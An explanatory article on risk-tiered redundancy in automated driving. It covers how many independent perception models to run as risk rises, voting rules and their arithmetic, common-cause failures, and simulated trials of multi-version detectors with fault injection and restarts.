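# Risk-tiered redundancy in safety-critical AI: using more independent models when the stakes are higher

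## What does it mean to vary the number of models with the risk?

Under risk-tiered redundancy, a safety-critical AI system runs more independent models when the situation is more dangerous. An automated vehicle, for example, relies on machine-learning models to find pedestrians, cars and traffic lights in its sensor data, and every model makes mistakes. Running several models on the same task and comparing their outputs catches some of these mistakes, but each extra model uses computing power, energy and time. A vehicle with risk-tiered redundancy might run one model on an empty road and three at a busy junction.

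A *version* is one of several models that do the same task but are built differently so that they fail differently. A *missed hazard* is a real danger, such as a pedestrian in the vehicle's path, that the system as a whole fails to act on. A *false alarm* is a response to a danger that isn't there, such as braking hard for a nonexistent pedestrian. The *voting rule* combines the versions' outputs into one. With *fixed redundancy*, the same number of versions runs at all times. A tiered scheme sorts situations into levels of risk, called *tiers*, each with a set number of versions and a set voting rule. A *trigger* is the signal or rule that moves the system from one tier to another. *Escalation* means spending extra computation on an input, whether by adding versions or by using a more compute-intensive model.

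### From sensors to steering

*Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) divides automated driving into perception, prediction, planning and actuation. Perception turns camera images, radar returns and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects and their positions. Prediction estimates where those objects will move. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and actuation, or control, converts them into steering, acceleration and braking. Mistakes in one stage affect later stages. For example, if perception leaves a cyclist off the list, planning cannot account for the cyclist when choosing a path.

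A second version can be added at any of these steps. Cheng and colleagues give examples for each, such as stereo cameras beside lidar for perception, or a rule-based predictor beside a learned one. Versions are easiest to compare at the perception step, because two detectors either mark the same object or they do not. Planners are harder to compare because two of them can propose different paths that are both safe. One remedy is to reduce their outputs to a few commands, such as "brake" or "continue", and vote on those.

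Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). If such a network has no separate list of objects, a second version has to be a second complete driving system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that represents objects explicitly and has a separate layer to verify each planned path. That layer is a useful check against physical limits and traffic law, but it is not a second version of the model that made the plan.

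Risk tiers subdivide the system's *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft UN regulation for automated driving, lists what manufacturers must describe, including geographic limits, road types, lighting and other road users. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the regulation in June 2026. The empty road and the busy junction are both inside the domain, and a higher tier does not allow the vehicle to drive outside it.

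### One car, two tiers

Suppose a car with two tiers is driving through a town at 50 km/h early in the morning (the figures are illustrative). On a straight, empty road, the car is in the lower tier. One version, a camera-based object detector, processes every frame, and the planner acts on its output alone.

The car's map shows a junction with a pedestrian crossing ahead. The developer has set the trigger to fire 100 metres before any such junction, or about seven seconds at this speed. Two more detectors start, each with a different network design and different training data. Their output takes a little time to become steady, so the trigger depends on the map rather than on a pedestrian appearing.

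A woman steps out from behind a parked van. The first detector misses her because the van hides most of her body, but the other two both mark a pedestrian in nearly the same place. The upper tier's voting rule is "act if two of three agree", so the car brakes. In the lower tier, which runs only the first detector, the car would have driven on. After the junction, the system waits until the road has been clear for a few seconds, then stops the two extra detectors and returns to the lower tier. Without that wait, it could flip back and forth between tiers in light traffic.

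The vote itself takes some work, since detectors produce boxes around objects and no two boxes match exactly. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, set out a standard procedure. Software pools the boxes from all versions and groups those that have the same label and overlap enough. In their experiments the shared area had to be at least half of the total area that the two boxes cover. Then one of three rules applies:

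- affirmative: keep every object that at least one version found;
- consensus: keep an object that at least half of the versions found;
- unanimous: keep only an object that all versions found.

The affirmative and consensus rules would keep the detection of the woman behind the van, but the unanimous rule would discard it. The affirmative rule would also keep every false detection that any one detector produced, and the car would brake for some of them. With only two versions, half means one, so the consensus rule is the same as the affirmative rule, and a real majority vote would need a third version.

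### Four kinds of redundancy

Engineers use "redundancy" for several arrangements that protect against different faults. A tiered scheme could switch any of them on and off, so it matters which one a developer means.

**Copies of one model on spare hardware** guard against a broken chip. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, an entry in the design pattern catalogue of the Australian research agency CSIRO, cites Tesla's driving computer, in which two AI chips must agree. The entry also recommends identical copies as a remedy for uncertain AI components, which overstates what copies can do. Two working chips that run the same model on the same image produce the same answer, so if one copy misses a pedestrian behind a van, the other does too.

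**Different models** guard against errors of the model itself. *N-version Machine Learning System*, a page from the Laboratory for System Dependability at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, describes a test in which researchers gave 980 images of a handwritten zero to three different kinds of classifier. Only two of the images were misclassified by all three. Handwritten digits are far easier to classify than street scenes, but a tiered scheme relies on the same principle. Different models can still fail on the same input because of a single cause, such as low sun or a gap in their common training data. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*.

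**Different sensors** guard against the limits of a single way of measuring. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that lidar captures shape precisely, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works through rain and fog. Adding sensors does not necessarily add versions. Waymo's fast perception component fuses all three into one model, which can still make one mistake about all of them. The trade publication Electronics360 describes a system from Mobileye, an Israeli developer, with one channel for cameras and another for radar and lidar. Each builds a picture of the surroundings independently, so the channels differ in both sensor and model. Adding more sensors of the same type helps less. In a driving simulator, Nagao and Machida found that three different models on one camera left fewer shared errors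 than one model on three cameras mounted side by side.

**A larger model for hard scenes** adds computation but not an independent judgment. Waymo pairs its fast component with a slower vision-language model, which processes images and text together and helps with rare scenes such as a burning vehicle by the road. Both outputs feed a single decoder instead of being put to a vote. Research systems vary the computation even more. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the driving model only when the situation requires it, for instance after a change of route or when the stored path is no longer valid. In one simulated test, it skipped the model on over 71% of control steps. When the model does run, no second driving model evaluates the same scene. *DriveFoundry* (2026) ties extra reasoning to the system's own score for its current plan. If the system has overlooked a pedestrian,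 the same error may affect both the plan and the score.

These last designs are easily confused with risk-tiered redundancy because they also use more computation in difficult moments. They are forms of escalation, and they may well improve driving. But evidence that a larger model helps in hard scenes does not show that adding a second, different model would help, or vice versa.

### Where the idea comes from

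The practice of running different versions began with ordinary software. In 1977 Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen defined N-version programming as independently writing two or more equivalent programs from one specification. Copies of a program share its bugs, so Avizienis and Chen wanted separate teams to write the programs and a vote among the outputs to decide the result.

Running every program every time took a lot of resources then too. Recovery blocks, an alternative, run one program first and try another only if the result fails a test. In the 1990s a group of researchers in Italy and Britain looked for a method between these two. Di Giandomenico (1993), in *Cost-effective and flexible scheme for software fault tolerance*, presented one that works in phases and aims for an acceptable result with the least effort. It became known as self-configuring optimistic programming, or SCOP.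 Chiaradonna, Bondavalli and Strigini, in *Comparative Performability Evaluation of RB, NVP and SCOP*, found that in the case they modelled, SCOP was as likely as N-version programming to produce a correct result, and performed better because it ran some programs only after an error made them necessary.

SCOP is the closest precedent for risk tiers, but it runs more versions when the results so far show that something has gone wrong. A tiered vehicle runs more versions when the place or the traffic is dangerous, before anything has gone wrong. In the lower tier it cannot wait for a visible error, because a single detector that misses a pedestrian produces no disagreement and no error message. The favourable result for SCOP therefore does not carry over to a vehicle that runs one version most of the time.

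Fumio Machida, a computer scientist at Tsukuba, applied the older N-version idea to machine learning in 2019. *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* points out that copies of a trained model, like copies of a program, repeat the same error on the same input. Unlike a program, a model may change its answer when the input changes slightly. A designer can therefore vary the model, the input or both. Machida's two- and three-version designs have no way to switch versions on or off.

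Other researchers made the decision depend on the risk but kept the number of models constant. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) examines vehicles that follow one another closely in a platoon. The system accepts more uncertainty from its model when the situation is less risky, which allows shorter gaps between vehicles. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) combines three image classifiers and gives more weight to those whose typical mistakes would be less dangerous.

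In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025), John deVadoss, of a blockchain industry group, and Matthias Artzt, of Deutsche Bank, propose adjusting the voting rule to the stakes. They borrow from the theory of computer networks in which some machines may fail in arbitrary ways or even send false messages. Such a network needs at least 3*f* + 1 modules to tolerate *f* faulty ones, so tolerating one faulty module requires four in total and about four times the computation. They cite the Space Shuttle's redundant flight computers as a precedent. They concede that the extra computation may be impractical for very large models or when time is short, and that the guarantee fails if one flaw affects more than *f* modules at once.

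They suggest, in part of one sentence, that designers could match the voting rule to the stakes by requiring "unanimity for extremely sensitive actions, majority for routine ones". They did not test this. The suggestion varies the strictness of the vote but not the number of modules, so it is only half of a tiered scheme.

The suggestion is also ambiguous for a car. If braking is the sensitive action and requires unanimity, one detector that misses a hazard can prevent an emergency stop, so the car will miss more hazards. If driving on is the sensitive action, one detector can stop the car, so there will be more false alarms. In the authors' example, four of five modules classify an object as a plastic bag, the fifth classifies it as a person, and the car drives on, which is right only if the four are right. A developer who wants stricter agreement at junctions must therefore specify which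 action requires it, and it will often be safer to let a minority of versions slow the car down.

The network theory also may not carry over well to AI. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested groups of language-model agents that exchanged messages to settle on a number, and a single disruptive agent was enough to make agreement collapse. Detectors in a car avoid this problem if they send their results to a simple voter and never negotiate with each other, but the system then depends on the voter not failing.

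### What has to be true for it to work

A tiered scheme is worth having only if four conditions hold together.

Extra versions catch some of what a single model misses. In simulator tests by Nagao and Machida, the average share of detections that at least one version got right rose from 0.806 with one model to 0.904 with two and 0.932 with three. Pairing a detector with a close relative gave only 0.845, while pairing it with one of a different design gave 0.922. These figures are a ceiling, because they assume a voting rule that always picks the right version. The gain was smaller under real rules. On a standard accuracy score, the first model alone reached 0.522, while three models reached 0.584 with the affirmative rule but only 0.481 with the unanimous rule. One of the other detectors scored 0.588 on its own, so a developer should try a better single model before using three.

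*Risk is concentrated.* Suppose that the upper tier covers a fifth of driving time but three fifths of the missed hazards, and that two extra versions would halve the misses whenever they ran. Fixed redundancy would then cut missed hazards by 50%. The tiered scheme would cut them by 30%, for a fifth of the extra computation. If the missed hazards were spread evenly over driving time, the tiered scheme would cut them by only 10%, the same as switching the extra versions on at random for a fifth of the time.

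*The trigger fires in time.* If it fired in time for only half of the upper-tier hazards, the 30% would fall to 15%. A trigger that depends on the map can give early warning of a junction, but not of a child who runs into a quiet street.

In the same example, the car runs 1.4 versions on average instead of three. It still needs a computer that can run all three at the junction, so the developer cannot fit a smaller one. The scheme can save energy, produce less heat, and free computing time for other tasks on quiet roads. If the car has no use for that time and the energy saved is small, running all three versions throughout is simpler and avoids the risk of the trigger failing.

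## How much can another model reduce the chance of a missed hazard?

In tests on conventional software, a two-of-three vote among versions reduced failures by a factor of about 2 to 64, depending on the programs and the conditions. Much of that variation comes from how often the versions fail on the same input. Versions do not fail independently, but if they did, and each missed 1% of hazards, the vote would miss about one thirtieth as many hazards as a single version.

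### The arithmetic of voting

Let *m* be the chance that one version misses a given hazard, and *a* the chance that it raises an alarm at a given harmless object. The examples below use an illustrative 1% for both. Assume for now that failures are independent, so a miss by one version doesn't make a miss by another more likely.

If any one of *n* versions can raise the alarm, the system misses a hazard only when every version misses it, which has probability *m*ⁿ. It raises a false alarm when at least one version does, which has probability 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ, or slightly less than *n* times *a*.

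**Two of three must agree.** The system misses a hazard if exactly two versions miss it, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do. The probability is 3*m*²(1 − *m*) + *m*³, which simplifies to 3*m*² − 2*m*³. If each version's chance of a miss, *m*, is 1%, the system's is 0.0298%.

**Three of five must agree.** The system misses a hazard if at least three versions miss it, which has probability 10*m*³(1 − *m*)² + 5*m*⁴(1 − *m*) + *m*⁵, or about 0.001%. Replacing *m* with *a* gives the false alarm rate for both majority rules.

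If both versions must detect a hazard before the system responds, a miss by either one is enough for the system to miss it. The probability of this is 2*m* − *m*², where *m* is each version's chance of a miss. When *m* is 1%, the result is 1.99%, almost double the rate for one version. A developer who adds a second detector at junctions and requires both to agree before the car brakes has made the car more likely to hit someone there.

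| Rule for raising the alarm | Missed hazards, independent failures | Missed hazards, a tenth of misses shared | False alarms, independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of two | 0.01% | 0.108% | 1.99% |
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 0.100% | 2.97% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 1.89% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.030% | 0.124% | 0.030% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.101% | 0.001% |

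The third column drops the assumption of independence. It supposes that a tenth of each version's misses are common-cause failures that affect all versions at once. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor, β. Each version's 1% then splits into 0.1% that all versions share and 0.9% that is its own. A two-of-three vote misses all of the shared part, plus the hazards that two versions happen to miss separately:

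β*m* + 3[(1 − β)*m*]² − 2[(1 − β)*m*]³ = 0.1% + 0.024% = 0.124%

Out of 10,000 hazards, one version misses 100, three versions with a majority vote miss about 12, and five miss about 10. The fourth and fifth versions together prevent only about two misses. Adding more versions can't reduce the total below 10, because every version misses those 10 hazards.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause affects either every version or none. In practice, glare might blind two cameras out of three. The figure of one tenth is also an assumption, and a developer has no reason to expect it to hold for a particular set of detectors.

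### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence used conventional programs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write separate programs from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The 27 programs each had to pass 200 random tests first. In 1984, the researchers ran them all on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

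Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. From each program's failure rate, the researchers calculated that if failures were independent, two or more programs would fail together on about 126 of the million tests. They actually did so on 1,255. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

About half of the faults the researchers found occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the task used limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees. The specification was clear on both points.

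Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. The experiment was limited to one task, the longest program had only about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. But the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also introduced several of the shared faults.

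In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) reported that the average two-of-three system still failed 19 times less often than the average single program on these data. Given the programs' individual failure rates, it would have failed more than 600 times less often if the failures had been independent. A developer who assumed independence would therefore have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of more than 30.

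Littlewood and colleagues also examined a second experiment, with 20 programs, in which researchers simulated sensor failures. Voting reduced failures 64-fold in one of its six conditions and only about twofold in another. The two largest gains came in the two conditions where single programs failed most often, but the data from the 27 programs showed no such pattern. The gain in one set of conditions is therefore a poor guide to the gain in another. Developers of a tiered vehicle have to measure the gain in the conditions where the extra versions will run, rather than rely on measurements from easy roads.

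### Some hazards are hard for every version

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explain why keeping the teams apart was not enough. They imagine all the programs developers might write for a task. The difficulty θ(*x*) of an input *x* is the share of those programs that fail on it. The average of θ over all inputs is the failure rate *p* of a typical single program.

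Two versions picked at random both fail on input *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this comes to

*p*² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty, a measure of how unevenly it is spread. Independence would give *p*² alone. The extra term disappears only if every input is equally hard, which is not how roads are. A pedestrian in daylight is easy for almost any detector, and a pedestrian in dark clothes behind a parked van is hard for almost any detector. Separate teams can work without any contact and still produce versions that fail together.

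The same reasoning applies to majority votes. The table below shows three sets of hazards that differ only in how much difficulty varies from one hazard to another. A single version misses 1% of each set on average.

| How the 1% arises | Two of three | Three of five | Any one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hazard is equally hard | 0.030% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| One hazard in ten is missed 10% of the time, the rest never | 0.28% | 0.086% | 0.01% |
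| One hazard in fifty is missed half the time, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 0.25% |

In the last row, majority voting doesn't help, because each version misses the hazard half the time and so does the majority. On harder hazards, voting increases the chance of a miss. If each version misses a hazard 60% of the time, a majority vote of three misses it 65% of the time and a vote of five 68%. The "any one of three" rule misses it only 22% of the time.

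Eckhardt and Lee worked through several hypothetical distributions of input difficulty, since nobody had measured a real one. In one, a single version failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to get below one failure in a billion, but under their model it took seventeen. In another, the failure rate was lowest with seven versions and rose when more were added.

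The model is more useful for understanding the problem than for predicting a failure rate. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that the necessary parameters are difficult to estimate. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

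### Versions that differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each version to come from a different development method, so that an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. The chance that both versions fail is then

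*p*₁*p*₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

where the covariance is positive if the two methods find the same inputs hard, and negative if they find different inputs hard. With a negative covariance, the pair does better than independence.

In an invented example, half of all hazards occur at night. A camera detector misses 1.8% of hazards at night and 0.2% by day, while a thermal detector misses 0.2% at night and 1.8% by day. Each misses 1% overall. If detectors fail independently within each condition, two camera detectors would both miss 0.0164% of hazards. A camera and a thermal detector would both miss 0.0036%, which is less than the 0.01% expected if their failures were fully independent. The second model's overall accuracy therefore matters less than its ability to detect hazards in the conditions where the first model misses the most.

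Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to allocate different methods for certain systems in which one correct version is enough. For systems that need two of three versions to be correct, they found no simple result without assuming conditions that nobody could check in practice. So the theory gives clearer advice when any one model can raise the alarm than when a majority must agree.

The later review *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) distinguishes between letting teams differ by chance and forcing them to differ, for example by requiring different programming languages. For perception models, the equivalent would be requiring a different sensor, network design or set of training data. An easier option is to give the same model a slightly altered input. The review cites an experiment that did this with faulty programs from the launch-interceptor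 study. After a program failed, it failed again on a slightly altered input between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault.

Machida's *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* compares several ways to vary a classifier of handwritten digits. The best single model misclassified 1.09% of the test images. Three models based on different algorithms all failed on 0.66%. The shared failure rate fell to 0.42% with altered inputs and to 0.29% with different neural network designs, the best result. These shared failure rates count an image as covered if any one output is correct. With a majority vote, three models did not always beat the best single model, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one.

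### Do AI models make different mistakes from each other?

Three studies from 2026 tested independence again, with AI models as the programmers. Their figures are for programs rather than perception, so they do not carry over to a vehicle. But the studies are large, and they test whether a model from another company is different enough to count as a second version, which a vehicle developer also has to decide.

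Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the launch-interceptor experiment with 23 AI models in place of the students. Of 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They computed the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

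The researchers then formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and took a majority vote in each. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. This is a useful improvement, but much of it came from outvoting one bad program that failed 10,469 times, accounting for more than half of all the failures. The worst groups still failed 419 times because at least two of their members shared a fault.

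Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They calculated how much majority voting would improve the results if failures were independent, and how much of that improvement the voting actually produced. Three-version votes produced 43% of it and five-version votes produced 44%. When all versions came from one model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Changing the prompt made little difference. The best pair of models solved 97% of the problems in three-version votes, while the better model in that pair solved 98% on its own.

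In the same study, the programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases than on ordinary inputs. If the same is true on roads, risk-tiered redundancy may add versions in the situations where they are least independent. It could still be worthwhile, because difficult situations also have more misses to prevent, but a developer should expect a smaller reduction per version than the average suggests. Newer models may do better, since the twelve models tested did not include the largest systems of the time, and the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of others.

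*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing Littlewood and Miller's idea. The researchers paired programs written for the same three tasks, some by people before AI coding tools became common and others by 14 AI models. They counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed, which corresponds to "any one raises the alarm". Failures overlapped in pairs of AI-written programs, as they did in pairs of human-written ones. Mixed pairs, with one of each, usually did best. On one task, at a matched level of reliability, a mixed pair reduced failures by a factor of about 407, compared with 212 for two human-written programs and 119 for two AI-written ones.

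On another task, some pairs that mixed human and AI versions failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. About three quarters of the test inputs were hard for the human programmers, who failed on them around 43% of the time, but easy for the commercial AI models, which failed around 2.5% of the time. Some of the most extreme ratios in the study come from pools with very few remaining faults, so their exact size is unreliable. Their direction agrees with the theory that a version from a very different source adds more protection than another version from the same source.

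### When four modules outvote the one that sees a person

A majority vote can discard a correct warning. In their plastic-bag example, deVadoss and Artzt treat the outvoted fifth module as mistaken, but it would still be outvoted if it were right.

Whether driving on is reasonable depends on how the modules fail. Suppose the object is initially equally likely to be a person or a bag, and each module is wrong 1% of the time in either direction. If the modules fail independently, four of them would almost never miss the same person. When only the fifth module reports a person, the chance that it is right is then about one in a million, so overruling it makes sense.

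Now suppose that the four modules use cameras and the fifth uses lidar, and that glare hides one person in a thousand from all four cameras. That shared weakness raises the chance that the object is a person to about 9%. If hitting a person is a thousand times worse than braking for a bag, the car should brake whenever the chance exceeds about 0.1%. Even if bags are ten times as common as people at that spot, the chance is still about 1%, so the car should brake.

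deVadoss and Artzt recommend building the modules differently, for instance with cameras for some and radar for others. This is sound advice, but it works against their voting rule. The more the fifth module differs from the other four, the more its lone warning is worth, and a simple majority gives it no extra weight. One remedy is to group modules that share a sensor or training data and give each group a single vote. The result would then be one group against one, and the developer would need a rule for ties, which should favour slowing down.

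### Which voting rule suits which error?

The rule should follow from the error that does more harm.

- **If a missed hazard is worse,** let any one version raise the alarm. This is the only rule in the examples above that still helps with hazards that most versions miss.
- **If acting wrongly is worse,** require agreement. A swerve into the next lane is an example, because the car can usually brake in its own lane instead.
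- **If both errors matter about equally,** a majority vote reduces both, provided that the versions share few failures.

Letting any one version stop the car causes more false alarms, and there can be many because harmless objects far outnumber hazards. Suppose a car passes 1,000 harmless objects in an hour. With the 1% rates used above, one version would brake needlessly about 10 times in that hour. Three versions would do so about 30 times an hour if any one of them could stop the car, but only about once in three hours if two had to agree. Passengers would not accept 30 emergency stops an hour, and each stop also endangers the traffic behind.

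The car can reduce the effect of false alarms by matching its response to the number of versions that raise a warning. One version's warning could make the car ease off and prepare to brake, while two versions' agreement could trigger hard braking. A false alarm by one version would then slow the car only a little. Slowing down also gives the other versions more time to detect a real pedestrian. To protect a pedestrian whom only one version detects, the car must slow enough to be able to stop if the warning persists.

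Tiers also reduce false alarms, because the sensitive rule can be limited to the upper tier. If a fifth of those 1,000 objects are in that tier, "any one of three" produces about 6 false alarms in the hour, instead of the 30 it would produce if applied to every object. A change of tier should therefore change the voting rule as well as the number of versions, and a developer has to calculate the rates of missed hazards and false alarms for each combination.

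### How many versions should the upper tier have?

Two or three versions are enough for most schemes. In the beta-factor example, raising an alarm when either of two versions detected a hazard missed 0.108% of hazards, almost as few as the 0.101% missed by a majority vote of five. It used less than half the computation but raised many more false alarms. A third version makes a majority vote possible, but further versions help little because shared failures cause most of the remaining misses.

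Making the versions more different has a larger effect than adding more of them. If the developer keeps three versions and a majority vote but cuts the shared part of the misses from a tenth to a twentieth, the system misses 0.077% of hazards, fewer than with five versions that share a tenth. The results on AI-written code also support this. Votes of three programs from the two models whose failures overlapped least delivered 59% of the improvement that independent failures would allow, while votes of five across all the models delivered 44%.

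A developer choosing a second version should therefore test the candidates on upper-tier hazards and count how many each one misses that the first version also misses. The candidate with the fewest shared misses may not be the most accurate. If every candidate misses nearly the same hazards as the first version, the money is better spent on a different sensor or new training data than on a third and fourth model.

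## What happened when driving systems were tested with two or three models?

In simulated driving, three object detectors with a majority vote avoided every collision after researchers damaged one of them. With two detectors that had to agree, the car crashed in most runs after one was damaged. Most of this research comes from Machida's group at Tsukuba. It provides good evidence that redundancy can protect a car from a broken model, but much less evidence about the ordinary mistakes of working models. None of the trials added models when the scene became more dangerous.

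### Three detectors, one of them damaged

*Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2024) reports a closed-loop test in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what its sensors record next. The car followed another vehicle along one short, single-lane route. Its detectors were the small, medium and large variants of YOLOv5, a widely used object detection model.

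The researchers overwrote parameters in a randomly chosen layer of a detector with random values to imitate a memory fault or a cyberattack. The damage lasted for the whole run. A damaged detector drew many boxes where there were no objects and could miss the vehicle in front.

With three detectors, the voter output an object if two of them gave it the same label and boxes that overlapped by more than 80%. With two detectors, both had to agree. If there was no agreement, the voter output nothing, and the car did not update its speed or acceleration. The researchers ran each combination of detectors ten times, for 620 to 710 frames per run.

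| Detectors running | Runs with a collision | Average frame of first collision |
|---|---|---|
| One, healthy | 0 of 10 for each variant | none |
| One, damaged | 9 of 10 for each variant | 89 to 119 |
| Two, both healthy | 0 of 10 | none |
| Two, one damaged | 6 and 7 of 10 in two combinations | 64 and 66 |
| Two, both damaged | 9 of 10 | 64 |
| Three, all healthy | 0 of 10 | none |
| Three, one damaged | 0 of 10 in both combinations | none |
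| Three, two damaged | 5 and 7 of 10 in two combinations | 272 and 335 |
| Three, all damaged | 8 of 10 | 187 |

The pairs did badly because the car kept going when its two detectors disagreed. It started each run already moving and close to the vehicle ahead. A damaged detector rarely matches a healthy one, so the voter usually gave no output and the car hit the vehicle in front. One healthy detector on its own never caused a collision, so under this rule the second detector only added another way to fail. Slowing down whenever the detectors disagreed might have prevented many of these collisions, but the researchers did not test that rule.

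With two of three detectors damaged, the first collision came much later than with a single damaged detector. Wen and colleagues suggest that the delay could give the car time to take evasive action. That would help only if another part of the system noticed the fault in the meantime.

The trial was small. The three-detector system with one damaged detector completed 20 runs without a collision, but a system that crashes in one run out of seven would also do that about 5% of the time. A larger limitation is that working detectors never caused a collision, alone or in a group. The route was too easy to reveal their natural errors, so the trial cannot show whether adding a second or third working detector would prevent collisions from such errors.

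### Restarting detectors to keep a healthy majority

A majority vote fails once most of the versions are damaged, and Machida (2025) concluded in a talk on this research that such a system also needs a way to recover. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025) added a recovery method called rejuvenation. At fixed intervals, their system restarts a detector by loading a clean copy from protected memory, even if nothing seems wrong with it.

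The researchers used the same three YOLOv5 variants on eight routes in four simulated towns. Each run took about 30 seconds. All three detectors began healthy. Each became damaged after eight seconds on average and could later stop working altogether. A restart every three seconds took one detector out of service for about half a second. The car crashed in none of the 40 runs with restarts and in 33 of the 40 runs without them.

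On one route, Wen and colleagues also varied the time between restarts, with five runs at each interval. The car crashed in none of the runs with restarts every three seconds, one at five seconds, two at seven and three at nine.

Two features of the set-up made restarts look more effective than they might be in a real car. First, the system gave priority to damaged detectors in two thirds of its restart choices. The simulation included a record of which detectors were damaged, but in a real car this would often be uncertain. Second, damage occurred very quickly. In a separate calculation in the same paper, the researchers assumed that damage takes 1,523 seconds on average, about 190 times as long as in the simulation. The three-second interval therefore doesn't show how often a real car should restart its models.

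The trial is still relevant to tiers because the number of active versions changed while the car was moving. During each restart, the system dropped from three versions to two, and the voting rule changed from "two of three" to "both must agree". With a restart every three seconds, this happened about ten times per run, and the car did not crash. But a clock or a fault caused each change, regardless of traffic. Each drop also lasted only half a second, whereas a tiered car might spend many minutes with one version before it needed the others.

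### When silence counts as success

One result in the same paper seems to favour two versions over three. Wen and colleagues trained three image classifiers on German traffic signs, then damaged each by changing one value in its first layer. Accuracy fell from 92–96% to 75–77%. On average, the errors that two healthy models shared made up 37% of the errors of whichever model made more. The researchers put these figures into a mathematical model of damage, failure and restarts to estimate how often each system would avoid giving a wrong answer.

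| System | Without regular restarts | With regular restarts |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Two versions | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| Three versions | 90.3% | 95.3% |

Two versions score better because their voter may skip an answer when they disagree, and skipped answers don't count as errors. The researchers caution that this ranking doesn't hold where skipping is unsafe. In their own 2024 driving trial, for example, a voter that skipped answers led to collisions in six or seven runs out of ten.

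The paper's intermediate results give another reason to doubt the ranking. They include a reliability of 0.927 when all three models are damaged, but 0.882 when only one is damaged. Damaging the two healthy models would not plausibly make the system more reliable, and the estimate for three versions depends on these values. The benefit of restarts is more convincing because it appears for all three systems and agrees with the driving trial.

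### Weighting votes by the harm a mistake would do

A majority vote treats all mistakes alike, although some are far more dangerous than others. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida graded the severity of mistaking each traffic sign for another. Mistaking a pedestrian crossing sign for a school crossing sign has severity 0, because the driver should be careful either way. Mistakes with minor effects have severity 1. Mistaking a 30 km/h limit for 80 km/h has severity 2, because it could cause a serious accident.

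The researchers gave these grades scores of 0, 1 and 10. They multiplied each confusion's score by how often a model made that confusion, then added the results to get the model's risk score. A model's weight in the vote was inversely proportional to its risk score. The three classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, received weights of 0.126, 0.301 and 0.573.

If each model votes for one sign, the other two models can never change the result, because EfficientNetB0's weight is greater than theirs combined. In *weighted soft voting*, each model instead gives a probability for every sign. The system multiplies these by the model's weight, adds up the results for each sign, and picks the sign with the highest total. The other two models can then outweigh EfficientNetB0 if they both give a high probability to the same sign and EfficientNetB0's highest probability is low.

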